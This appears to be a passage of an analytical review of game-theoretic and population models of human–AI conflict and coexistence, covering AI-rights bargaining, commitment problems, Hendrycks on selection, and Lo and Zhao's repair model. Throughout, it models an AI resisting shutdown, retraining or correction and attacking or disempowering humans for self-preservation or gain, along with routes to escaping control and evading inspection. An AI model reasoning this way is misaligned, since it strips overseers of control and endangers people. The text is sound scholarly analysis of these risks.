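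A purely self-interested AI would not change its behaviour because of a clearer instruction, so most of these models seem to have been trying to finish the task they were given. However, nothing serious depended on the maths problems, and no model had the option that gives Saklakov's AI its reason to fight, a takeover that would make it permanently safe from shutdown.

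## Whether humans and AI could make a bargain and keep it

Saklakov's AI can cooperate or fight, but it cannot negotiate. Countries in conflict usually negotiate, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why they ever go to war, when some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. The law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein apply this reasoning to humans and AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They propose that governments let AIs make contracts, own property and sue.

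### Deals that beat war

Suppose that humans and an AI both want a stake worth 1, such as control of the world's computers and power stations. If they fight, the winner takes it all. The AI wins with probability 0.7, and the war does 0.1 of damage to each side whoever wins. The AI therefore expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and humans expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 of the stake is better than war for both. This range is 0.2 wide, equal to the total damage from the war.

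The range exists even if the AI cares nothing for people. It also exists if the AI would lose nothing by fighting, since humans would still give up something to avoid their own losses. But the deal may be bad for humans. If defeat could mean extinction, they may put their losses from war at 0.3 instead of 0.1. They would then expect to gain nothing from fighting and would accept any share, however small. An AI that was certain to win without losses would not settle for less than everything at stake.

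According to Fearon's theory, the parties may miss a deal that both would prefer to war if they disagree about who would win. If humans think the AI has a 0.4 chance of winning, they expect 0.5 from war and will offer the AI at most 0.5, but the AI wants at least 0.6. The AI can't correct the mistake just by announcing its strength, because a weaker AI would make the same announcement to get better terms. Salib and Goldstein therefore oppose giving AIs a broad right to privacy, which would make their abilities harder to judge.

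### When the AI is getting stronger

A deal can also fail when both sides know the odds. Suppose there are two periods, each with a stake of 1, and the winner of a war keeps everything from then on. The AI's chance of winning is 0.3 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. Each side again loses 0.1 if they go to war.

If humans attack at once, they have a 0.7 chance of winning both stakes, which is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they keep the peace, they get at most 1 in the first period, which is the whole first stake. In the second period the AI expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from war, so it will insist on at least that much, leaving humans at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to humans, so they attack.

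Both sides could do better than war now, which gives humans 1.3 and the AI 0.5. If the AI let humans have the whole first stake and 0.35 of the second, humans would get 1.35 and the AI 0.65. But by the second period the AI could get 0.8 by fighting, so humans have no reason to believe a promise to give them the 0.35. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. When the problem comes from one side's rising power, Salib and Goldstein call it the Thucydides Trap, after the ancient historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the growth of Athens.

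With only two periods, humans would prefer peace if they could keep the AI's later chance of winning below 0.8. A longer future gives humans a much stronger reason to attack early, because an early victory is worth more. With ten periods, attacking at once is worth 6.9 to humans and peace at most 2. Humans would then prefer peace only if the AI's chance of winning rose from 0.3 to no more than about 0.36.

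### Why both sides attack under present law

Salib and Goldstein begin with a simpler model, in which humans and an AI each choose once, at the same time. The AI is moderately powerful, so it might defeat humanity but might also lose. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first, then the humans' payoff.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

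If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore the AI's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever humans do. The same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

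The payoffs reflect the AI's position under present law, which treats it as the property of the company that made it. The company owns all of the AI's time and earnings, so any work the AI does towards its own goals is a loss to the company. An owner whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. If the AI resists, the police and the government will side with the owner, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. Threatening the AI with punishment would not deter it, because it already expects its owner to delete or reprogram it.

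An "attack" by humans here includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals, so the AI could win and leave people disempowered but alive. The conclusion that conflict is the default also depends on assuming that a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that different payoffs would produce different games, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

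### A right not to be harmed

Salib and Goldstein think that forbidding owners from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent would do little by itself. The owner could still make the AI spend nearly all its time on human goals, so humans would then choose between exploiting the AI and leaving it alone.

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
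| AI obeys | 1,500; 3,500 | 3,000; 3,000 |

The AI now does better to obey humans who exploit it, since 1,500 is more than 1,000, and humans do better to exploit an obedient AI than to leave it alone. Exploitation and obedience are therefore an equilibrium in which nobody attacks. But if humans stopped exploiting the AI, it would do better to attack them.

The equilibrium is also fragile. In effect, the new right moves 1,500 from humans to the AI. The transfer must be more than 1,000, or the AI will rebel, and less than 2,000, or humans will no longer gain by exploiting it. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the transfer would have to be more than 1,000 and less than 999, which is impossible. Salib and Goldstein conclude that in such cases no version of the right can produce a safe equilibrium.

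This is true if both sides make fixed choices, but they can also choose at random. With a transfer of 1,100 in the altered game, the AI attacks about 9% of the time in the only equilibrium. That is a terrible risk, but much better than the original game, where conflict is certain.

Their argument about credibility is stronger. Anything the AI gains from this right comes at humans' expense, so humans always have a reason to withdraw it. If the AI is becoming more powerful, they also have a reason to attack while they can still win. An AI that foresees this will not trust the promise and will attack first.

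### Contracts and repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein want rights that make both humans and AIs richer. Buyers and sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each gets 1 if they don't trade and 3 if they do, but if one takes the goods or the money and gives nothing in return, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without courts, neither side trades. If the victim can sue, cheating is no longer the better choice, and both keep the bargain.

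Humans and an AI could not use such a contract to promise not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left and nobody to sue. But they could make many small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. It would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue people who damaged it, because otherwise they could extort its earnings by threatening to destroy it. The law already gives these rights to corporations, whose goals also differ from those of the people they deal with.

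In the combined model, each round of trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends the game with the payoffs in the first table. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, so trade is worth more after 1,667 rounds. Humans and the AI would then both keep their promises out of self-interest.

This result relies on patience. With a discount factor of γ per round, trade that lasts forever is worth 3 / (1 − γ), which is more than 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it is worth 3,000, and adding rounds cannot raise it. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would in general only mean that more rounds were needed, which is wrong for a party this impatient. Trading often helps, because less time passes between rounds. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a hundred trades a year are worth about 2,850, and a thousand a year about 28,500.

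The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned before. A real AI would probably keep those earnings. It would then compare the 5,000 only with the value of future trade, so it would keep trading only while it expected many more rounds. If both sides knew which round was the last, each would attack in that round. Expecting this, each would attack in the round before, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace requires a game with no fixed end.

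Another assumption is that the winner's gains never grow. If an AI could earn 0.1% per round on the 5,000 it won, it would make 5 per round, more than the 3 it makes by trading. Trade therefore keeps the peace only if the AI can make more by trading with people than it could make alone with everything they own.

There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Salib and Goldstein also cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But none of these groups could replace the other's workers with copies of itself, as an AI might.

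### Peace that depends on trust

If lasting trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, but a hunter who expects to be abandoned goes after a hare. Likewise, humans and the AI each prefer to trade with a peaceful partner and to attack one that is about to attack, so both peace and war are equilibria.

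How much trust peace requires depends on how much trade is worth. Let V be the value of lasting trade to each side, and q the probability that the other side will be peaceful. Trading is worth qV on average, since a trader gets nothing if the other side attacks. Attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Trading is therefore better if

q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

| Value of lasting trade | Rounds of trade, without discounting | Trust needed |
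|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1,667 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 14,000 | 4,667 | 10% |

If trade were worth only slightly more than an attack, an AI would have to be almost certain of humanity's good intentions to choose peace. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than an attack in the long run, which would make peace the natural choice. They also argue that governments should grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans could take everything a weak AI produces, so paying it instead would be evidence that they mean to cooperate.

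One worry about giving AIs rights early is that the rights might be hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein reply that if an AI did something frightening, people would unite against sharing the world with AIs, and the rights would probably not stop them. If they are right, the rights are less dangerous to humans but also less reassuring to AIs, because an AI that behaved well would have to worry that people would turn on it for what another AI had done.

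Dependence can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without any new rights. Suppose the AI needs people to run its power stations and people need the AI to run their hospitals, so that a surprise attack is worth only 2,500 to either side, while peace is still worth 3,000. Each side prefers peace if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be peaceful. If only humans are dependent, and the AI can still gain 5,000 by attacking, it will attack whatever they do. Humans foresee this and attack too. A stable peace could turn back into a prisoner's dilemma as robots replaced the people in the power stations.

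*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) describes a more drastic answer to the problem of trust, proposed by Totschnig. Totschnig also uses an assurance game, and argues that humans and AGI could go to war even if both were well disposed, because each could destroy the other. Totschnig concludes that humanity should surrender in advance, provided that the chance of a cooperative AGI is above a fairly moderate threshold. Surrender would remove the AGI's reason for fear, but it would leave people defenceless if the AGI turned out to be hostile.

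Mossakowski and Grass find this too pessimistic. They object that the model gives each side a single turn and no options besides attack and surrender. In their view, people could show over time that they are willing to cooperate. They compare AI development to raising a child. Developers would begin with firm guidance and gradually hand over decisions as the AI proved cooperative, and they would discuss shutdowns and updates with it instead of announcing them.

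They also suggest replacing the usual equilibrium with the Berge equilibrium, in which each party does what is best for the other. This produces peace even with the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma. If humans hold back, they get 3,000 when the AI holds back too and nothing when it attacks, so an AI that wanted the best for them would hold back. But an AI that wants the best for humans is already close to aligned, so the proposal assumes much of what it needs to explain. Mossakowski and Grass write that a Berge equilibrium requires each side to know what the other wants, to believe that the other is trying to provide it, and to be able to detect betrayal. They add that current AI development meets none of these conditions.

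They also propose a shared signal, such as a publicly negotiated constitution, so that each side knows what to expect of the other. Traffic lights work this way, because a driver who sees green expects the other drivers to stop. A signal could help humans and an AI settle on peace in an assurance game, where each wants to match the other's choice, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would still gain by attacking, whatever the signal. Mossakowski and Grass leave open whether a stable equilibrium between humans and AGI exists.

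### Whether rights would make AI more dangerous

An AI that can own property can buy computers, weapons and political influence. Giving AIs rights might therefore speed up the shift in power that makes bargains fail. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make a difference only for AIs of moderate power. A weak AI would remain under human control with or without rights. If the first AI that people considered for rights were overwhelmingly strong, the decision would not matter, because "We are dead either way." For an AI in between, they think conflict is practically certain without rights, so granting rights would at worst delay it.

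Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a delayed war could be a worse one. Suppose, using the figures from the commitment problem, that the AI would win a war now with probability 0.3 and a later war with probability 0.9. If war now is certain without rights, and rights lead to either lasting peace or a later war, then rights reduce the chance of an AI victory only if peace lasts in more than two thirds of cases. If the chance of war without rights is only 50%, peace has to last in more than five sixths of cases. The argument for rights therefore depends heavily on the claim that conflict is otherwise almost certain, which comes from the payoffs they chose.

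Their main safeguard is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. It could also require them to report how they use their computing power and to give regulators copies of their models. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the AI to escape control, even if the violation had harmed nobody. An AI with property and contracts would at least have something to lose. But these penalties work only while regulators can detect violations and the AI values its place in the economy more than what it could seize.

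The other safeguard is to ensure that the AI would lose a lot in a war. Even an imperfect off switch would deter an attack if it had a moderate chance of working. Governments could also prepare to destroy advanced chip factories if an AI took over, which would hurt the AI much more than it hurt people. This resembles nuclear deterrence and shares its dangers, such as a false alarm.

Trade might also remove the motive for an early attack, as Salib and Goldstein argue. Suppose that in the two-period example, peaceful trade adds 0.1 to the stake in each period, and war destroys this gain. The most that humans can get from peace then rises from 1.2 to 1.4, which is more than the 1.3 they expect from attacking. But with ten periods, trade would have to add about 0.49 per period to remove the motive. Modest gains from trade are therefore enough only if the future at stake is short or the AI's power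 grows slowly.

### When the AI no longer needs the bargain

A much stronger AI could ignore a court's judgment. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it lost every reason to keep the peace. It would need cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and that worked too fast for people to destroy those things first.

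Even a slight risk of defeat, or slight losses from fighting, would leave room for a deal, though perhaps not much. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning a stake worth 1 and would lose 0.01 by fighting, it would demand at least 98% of the stake. Humans could keep at most 2%, which might be plenty if the stake were the solar system but not if it were the Earth's farmland.

Trade may also stop being worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs eventually to do every job more efficiently than people, but they expect comparative advantage to keep people employed even then. An AI that is short of computer chips may hire people to maintain its machines so that it can use its chips for its own goals. People don't need advanced chips to live, so it can pay them in energy or medicines. But Salib and Goldstein accept that this fails if the AI is short of energy, which people also need.

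Salib and Goldstein add that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors, making energy abundant. This would save the bargain only if the next scarce resource were something people don't need, such as chips, and if people could still do useful work without using much of it. An AI that could also make as many chips and robots as it wanted would have no use for human workers. They suggest that people could learn new skills or enhance their brains, and that the law could stop AIs from getting better at the jobs people still do best. Such a law would have to restrain an AI that gained by breaking it, when people had the least to offer in return for obeying it.

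## Population models of humans and AI

Salib and Goldstein expect an AI to keep its bargains with people for as long as it gains by trading with them. In 1863 Samuel Butler made a similar but simpler argument, conjecturing that machines would treat people kindly because machines could not exist without people. Researchers have since written equations for how human and AI populations would affect each other's size. These models cover which kinds of AI would multiply and whether the human population would grow or shrink alongside them. They leave out negotiation, and most also leave out goals.

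### Butler's conjecture

Butler made his argument in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would look after us because they would rely on us as much as we rely on animals. They would need people to build, feed and repair them, and to turn worn-out machines into new ones. If Britain suddenly lost all its animals and could import nothing, many people would die, and Butler thought machines would do at least as badly without people.

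Butler himself saw the weak point, which is that the dependence lasts only until machines can reproduce without help. He noted that people had an interest in bringing this about and that some machines already made other machines. He did not find the prospect comforting either, since his letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.

A recent forum post, *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, applies the argument to an AI that wants only to learn and grow, and that relies on people for electricity, electronics and new information. Such an AI would have reason to prevent nuclear wars and engineered pandemics, much as farmers protect their herds. Commenters replied that the AI would lose this reason once robots could maintain it. One added that farmers also keep hens in battery cages. Dependence gives an AI a reason to keep some people alive, but not to keep many of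 them or treat them well.

Even a self-sufficient AI might have some use for people as insurance. In *Living with AGI*, funnyfranco (2025) imagines an AI that keeps a small human population to restart its systems after a disaster that disables electronics but leaves people unharmed. The essay calls this unlikely, because the AI could build its own backups and might regard even a few people as a threat.

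### Two populations competing for the same resources

Ecologists have a standard model of two species that compete for the same resources, the Lotka–Volterra competition equations. If H is the number of humans and A the number of units of AI, the equations in *Graphical Analysis of Lotka-Volterra Competition Model* become:

dH/dt = r₁H × (1 − (H + αA) / K₁)

dA/dt = r₂A × (1 − (A + βH) / K₂)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates when resources are plentiful. K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the largest size each population could sustain if the other were absent. α measures how much one unit of AI burdens humans, compared with one more human. If α is 0.05, twenty units of AI use up as much of what people need as one extra person. β measures how much one person burdens AI, compared with one more unit of AI.

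According to LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation*, two species can coexist only if each can increase from low numbers when the other is at its carrying capacity. Suppose that AI's carrying capacity, K₂, is ten times the human carrying capacity, K₁. A few humans in a world full of AI can increase only if αK₂ is less than K₁, so α must be below 1/10. This means that each unit of AI must slow human population growth less than a tenth as much as an additional human does. By the same reasoning, AI persists alongside humans only if β, the effect of one human on AI growth relative to that of one unit of AI, is below 10.

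The table shows what happens in the long run if the world could support 10 billion people or 100 billion units of AI.

| α | β | Humans | Units of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 5.6 billion | 88.9 billion |
| 0.2 | 2 | None | 100 billion |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 billion | None |
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 billion or none | None or 100 billion |

In the last row, the starting numbers determine which population survives. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) describes the same possibilities using the example of red and grey squirrels: one species always wins, the species that establishes itself first wins, or both persist.

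LibreTexts warns against a rule found in many textbooks, that two species coexist if each inhibits itself more than it inhibits the other. Suppose a unit of AI burdens people only 0.2 times as much as another person would (α = 0.2), and a person burdens AI only 0.5 times as much as another unit of AI would (β = 0.5). Humans still die out in this example because there are so many units of AI.

The coexistence condition does not depend on growth rates, so an AI population that multiplies a thousand times faster than ours does not drive us out for that reason alone. But carrying capacities matter, and they can change. If AI industry expanded until the world could support a thousand times as many units of AI as people, α would have to be below a thousandth for the two to coexist. An expanding AI population would have to keep reducing the burden each unit places on people, or it would eventually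 crowd them out.

The model also assumes that each population can only harm the other. It leaves out benefits such as an AI growing food or curing diseases, so it is better suited to describing an AI that competes with people than one that works for them.

### Hendrycks on selection among AIs

The competition equations treat α as fixed, but AIs differ, and some kinds will spread faster than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection acts on anything that varies and competes, and that a selfish species usually does better than one that makes sacrifices for other species. Competition would push companies and armies to develop AIs that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. In the equations, α would rise as AIs that left less for people outcompeted those that left more. Hendrycks concludes that this could lead to catastrophe,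 but not that it must.

Selfishness is less of an advantage when the other species controls reproduction. Wheat and dairy cattle have spread across the world because farmers choose to breed plants and animals that are useful to people. Developers and their customers now decide which AIs to copy. Hendrycks's argument works only if competition leads these people to copy AIs that harm humanity, or if they lose control of the copying. The first is quite possible, since a company can profit from an AI that harms everyone else.

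### When failures make helping people pay

Butler thought machines would be kind to humans because they would depend on them, whereas Hendrycks expects selection to make AIs selfish. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Lo and Zhao worked out conditions under which selection would favour AIs that help people.

Their basic unit is the instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of an AI model. Instances that share an inherited pattern of behaviour, such as the copies of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In each cycle an instance does one of two things:

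- If it is *self-directed*, it spends all its resources on producing more instances.
- If it is *aligned*, it spends a fraction c of those resources on a service to humans, such as public health.

An AI is therefore "aligned" in this model if it provides a service to humans at some loss to itself, regardless of its goals. A lineage's aligned share is the fraction of its instances that do this in a given cycle.

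Helping humanity as a whole gives an AI lineage no advantage over other lineages. A healthier human population may build more computers, but these benefit every lineage, including those that gave no help. Selection favours helping only if people give something extra to the AIs that help them.

In the model, people do this mainly by repairing AIs after a failure. Instances of one lineage share software, data and hardware, so one fault can disable all of them. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI, which reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on a famous mathematical problem in September 2026. A shared failure happens with probability p in each cycle. People then restore each aligned instance with probability s, their targeting accuracy, and each self-directed instance with probability 1 − s. Targeting accuracy is 1 if people never make a mistake and 1/2 if they choose at random.

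Suppose p is 0.02, so a lineage fails once in 50 cycles on average. The service takes a tenth of an instance's resources, people target perfectly, and no lineage can repair itself. The table compares lineages over 49 normal cycles and one failure. Each percentage is relative to an imaginary lineage that provides no service and loses nothing in the failure.

| Aligned share | Size after 49 normal cycles | Fraction restored | Final size |
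|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 61% | 0.1 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 0.2 | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.5 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1 | 0.6% |

The lineage that never helps people grows fastest until the failure destroys it. The one that always helps survives the failure intact, but by then it is tiny. A lineage in which a fifth of instances help does best. Helping works like an insurance premium, lowering growth in a normal year but preventing ruin in a bad one. No AI has to understand this, because lineages with the wrong mixture become rare.

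Lo and Zhao derive a general formula for the aligned share that selection favours. If k is a lineage's capacity to repair itself, divided by humans' capacity to repair it, the formula is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k) / (2s − 1).

A negative result means a share of 0, and a result above 1 means a share of 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The rest is what a lineage loses by securing protection it could have had anyway, either because people restore self-directed instances by mistake or because the lineage can repair itself.

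With perfect targeting and no self-repair, the formula gives 0.02/0.10 = 0.20, as in the table. If s falls to 0.95, people wrongly restore one self-directed instance in 20, and the share falls to 0.20 − 0.98 × 0.05/0.9, or about 0.146. At s = 0.9 it is about 0.078, and below about 0.855 it is zero. With perfect targeting, the share reaches zero once self-repair is about a fifth of human repair capacity (k = 0.204). At that point lineages still benefit from human help, but not enough to offset what they give up for it.

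Butler's argument is therefore incomplete. An AI that depends entirely on people still has no incentive to serve them if they repair helpful and unhelpful AIs alike. Engineers normally try to prevent failures, but the formula implies that doing so can lower the share that selection favours. Cutting the chance of a shared failure from 2% to 0.1% per cycle reduces that share from 0.20 to at most 0.01.

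The result also depends on instances of one lineage choosing independently, so that some help while others do not. Lo and Zhao also examine the case in which all instances act together. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example with perfect targeting, alignment disappears once self-repair exceeds about 0.6% of human repair capacity, compared with about 20% when instances choose independently. Copies of the same model may well behave alike in similar circumstances, so the less favourable case is worth taking seriously.

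### The share that humans need

Selection favours whatever share makes AI lineages grow fastest, which may be too small to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao model human growth as

growth = growth without AI + exposure × (f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm).

Exposure is the influence of AI on human numbers, and it rises with the number of AI instances per person. Benefit and harm are the effects of aligned and self-directed activity. If exposure can rise without limit, humans need the aligned share to be above

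harm / (benefit + harm).

If the benefit is 17 and the harm is 3, humans need more than 3/20, or 0.15, of AI instances to be helping them. Perfect targeting gives a share of 0.20. Targeting that is 95% accurate gives 0.146, so the human population falls once AI becomes abundant. People would have to target correctly at least 95.4% of the time to reach 0.15. Even with perfect targeting, self-repair equal to about 5% of human capacity would take the share below 0.15.

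These figures assume that a unit of service helps people almost six times as much as a unit of self-directed activity harms them. If benefit and harm were equal, humans would need a share above one half. In this example, repair alone would not be enough, because the formula gives a share of at most 0.20. If exposure has an upper limit, the required share is lower, since humans' own growth can offset some of the harm.

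Lo and Zhao prove that humans decline towards zero if the aligned share is too low and AI can outgrow humans without their help. Very little self-repair is enough for such growth. If an instance normally leaves 1.5 successors per cycle, but after a failure its lineage can restore only 1% of its instances by itself, the lineage still grows by an average of 36% per cycle over many cycles. If human help could restore every instance, k is only 0.01. At 95% accuracy, the aligned share is then about 0.135, and the model predicts extinction.

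### How the incentive can disappear

The incentive to help people can vanish even if it is strong at first, for example through dilution. If people can carry out only a certain amount of repair, each instance gets less of it as the AI population grows. With perfect targeting and the lineage that can restore 1% of its own instances, the aligned share drops below 0.15 when the AI population is about five times as large, and reaches zero when it is about twenty times as large. This can happen without any change in the AIs' technology or people's judgement. Lo and Zhao prove that if AI can keep growing by itself, dilution ends alignment permanently. If humans also need some alignment to survive and AI outgrows them, humans die out. But some repairs are not diluted, because one software patch can fix any number of copies.

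A lineage can also spend resources on its own backup systems. In the example with perfect targeting, an instance that spends a tenth of its resources on service receives one full restoration, so each unit spent on service yields ten units of repair. If a unit spent on backup systems yields more than ten, selection favours abandoning service altogether. The change is abrupt because any resources still spent on service would yield less repair than they would if spent on backup systems.

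People may also stop targeting, because finding out which AIs are helpful takes effort, while everyone enjoys the benefits. Lo and Zhao divide humans into those who target and those who help AIs at random, and assume that children inherit their parents' habit. If the benefits are entirely public, people who target have fewer descendants and gradually disappear. The aligned share then falls to zero, and humans die out under the same conditions as with dilution. If people who target keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting can spread, but only once enough people already do it.

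This is the least realistic part of the model. Societies usually pay inspectors out of taxes rather than relying on inherited habits. Biological selection among people is also slow. If targeting reduced a family's growth by 1% per generation, the ratio of people who target to people who don't would take about 69 generations, or roughly 2,000 years, to halve. Free riding could spread much faster if people copied one another or governments cut inspection budgets, but the model includes neither process.

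In the paper's most hopeful result, people also reward aligned instances when nothing has failed, with a bonus equal to a fraction B of an instance's normal output. Selection then favours complete alignment if (2s − 1)B is at least c. With s = 0.95 and c = 0.10, a bonus of about 11% is enough. This holds even if failures never happen and AI can repair itself perfectly. But every aligned instance has to receive the bonus, and the model doesn't limit how much people can provide. If AIs came to produce nearly everything, people might not control enough resources to provide it.

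Governments could instead punish self-directed AIs, but when inspectors make mistakes, very harsh penalties can favour AIs that evade them. Any resulting alignment fades once the controls end, unless people continue to favour helpful AIs. If people then help AIs at random, serving people takes 5% of an instance's resources, and a human generation spans 50 cycles, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value within one generation.

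### Full dependence and the race

Butler's conjecture holds up better when AI cannot repair itself at all. Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers then cannot fall to zero, provided the harm from AI has an upper limit and people's capacity for repair shrinks with their numbers. As people become fewer, they restore fewer AIs after each failure. The AI population collapses, the harm stops and people recover. In one simulation, the aligned share was 0.20, below the 0.32 that humans needed, so the two populations repeatedly rose and fell.

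Humans are safer in the model than they would be in reality, because the equations allow a population to fall to any fraction of a person and grow back. If recovery requires at least a few thousand people, as Vermeer estimates, a fall below that number would lead to extinction. The result also no longer applies if AI can repair itself at all.

When AI can repair itself, the outcome may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated a world in which human repair capacity grows with the human population and AI can grow by itself. Humans again needed an aligned share of 0.32, and the simulation started below that. More repair capacity favoured more alignment, which helped the human population grow and so increased repair capacity further. But the AI population was also growing, and the harm grew with it. With the chosen values, humans had to expand their repair capacity to almost six times the AI's before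 the harm overtook them.

Two runs that differ only in when failures happened illustrate the race. In one, five failures during the first human generation slowed the AI population, and humans passed the threshold in the fourth generation, after which their numbers grew without limit. In the other, the AI population had only one failure in the first generation and grew too fast, and the human population declined towards zero. Humans passed the threshold within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. That figure applies to one set of starting values and is not an estimate of humanity's chances.

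### Chakraborty's model of mutual benefit

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI's dependence on people fades. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, April 2026) instead starts from a lasting mutualism, the biological term for a relationship in which each species supplies what the other needs. AI gives people predictions, memory and physical help in return for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission.

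The model gives every human and every AI a score for physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and gives each AI a further score for its development. All these scores together form a list x, which changes according to

dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³.

Here b is support from outside the relationship. The matrix A combines the forces that hold the scores down, such as governance and conflict, and subtracts the benefits that humans and AIs bring each other. The last term stops runaway growth.

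A version with only two scores, h for humans and a for AI, shows how this works:

dh/dt = 1 − qh + wa

da/dt = 1 − qa + wh

Here q is the strength of restraint, and w is the benefit each side gets from the other. If q is greater than w, both scores settle at 1/(q − w). With q = 1, they settle at 1 if there is no mutual benefit, at 2 if w is 0.5, and at 10 if w is 0.9. If w reaches 1, the two sides drive each other's growth without limit. Raising q to 2 makes the system more stable, but with w at 0.5 it lowers both scores from 2 to about 0.67.

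Chakraborty proves the same pattern for the full model. If the weakest restraint is stronger than the strongest mutual reinforcement, the system has exactly one equilibrium and reaches it from every starting point. More governance makes this condition easier to meet. In a stable system, more mutual benefit raises the equilibrium scores if outside support is never negative and a further technical condition holds.

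The paper calls this resting point a "coexistence equilibrium", but its definition requires only that the scores stop changing. In the two-score version with q = 1 and w = 0.5, suppose the outside support for humans changes from 1 to −1, as if AI industry were making the Earth less habitable. The system still has one stable equilibrium, with AI at 0.67 and humans at −0.67. This counts as coexistence under the paper's definition, even though human viability is below zero. The theorem therefore proves stability, but it implies human survival only if outside conditions favour people.

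Chakraborty also simulated a simpler system with four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. A coexistence index measured how far the first three stayed high together while conflict stayed low.

| Simulation | Coexistence index | Domination by AI | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive governance | 0.352 | 0 | 0.207 |

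Excessive governance scores badly partly because the index includes AI development as a benefit. Someone who cared only about human survival might rank excessive governance higher.

Chakraborty then tried 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and initial governance. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI, and 7% to a state in which neither side benefited much. The outcome depended mostly on the initial level of AI development. The main stability theorem does not cover these simulations, because its condition implies that every starting point leads to the same equilibrium. Chakraborty did check, however, that the system returns to the good equilibrium after small disturbances.

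The resemblance to Lo and Zhao's 52% is a coincidence. Lo and Zhao ran their model repeatedly from one starting point with different random failures, while Chakraborty ran a model with no randomness from different starting points. "Domination" in Chakraborty's model is also closer to disempowerment than to extinction.

In a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each setting affects the result, the coexistence index depended most on the benefit to humans (0.241), the benefit to AI (0.227), conflict caused by inequality between the two sides (0.215), and the rate at which governance recovers (0.179). Inequality had the largest effect on conflict (0.608). Increasing the benefit to AI improved coexistence only up to a point, after which AI began to dominate. The analysis did not cover what happens if AI stops needing people, the weak point Butler had already identified.

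### Which numbers anyone has measured

A population model can support a forecast only if somebody has measured the quantities in it. Ecologists can count squirrels in a wood and estimate how much one species reduces the growth of another, but nobody can yet make the equivalent measurements for humans and AGI.

| Quantity | Model | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI generations per human generation (25 to 120) | Lo and Zhao | Rough observation of training cycles and human generations |
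| Chance of a shared failure | Lo and Zhao | Chosen |
| Resources spent on the service | Lo and Zhao | Chosen |
| Targeting accuracy | Lo and Zhao | Chosen |
| AI's capacity to repair itself | Lo and Zhao | Chosen |
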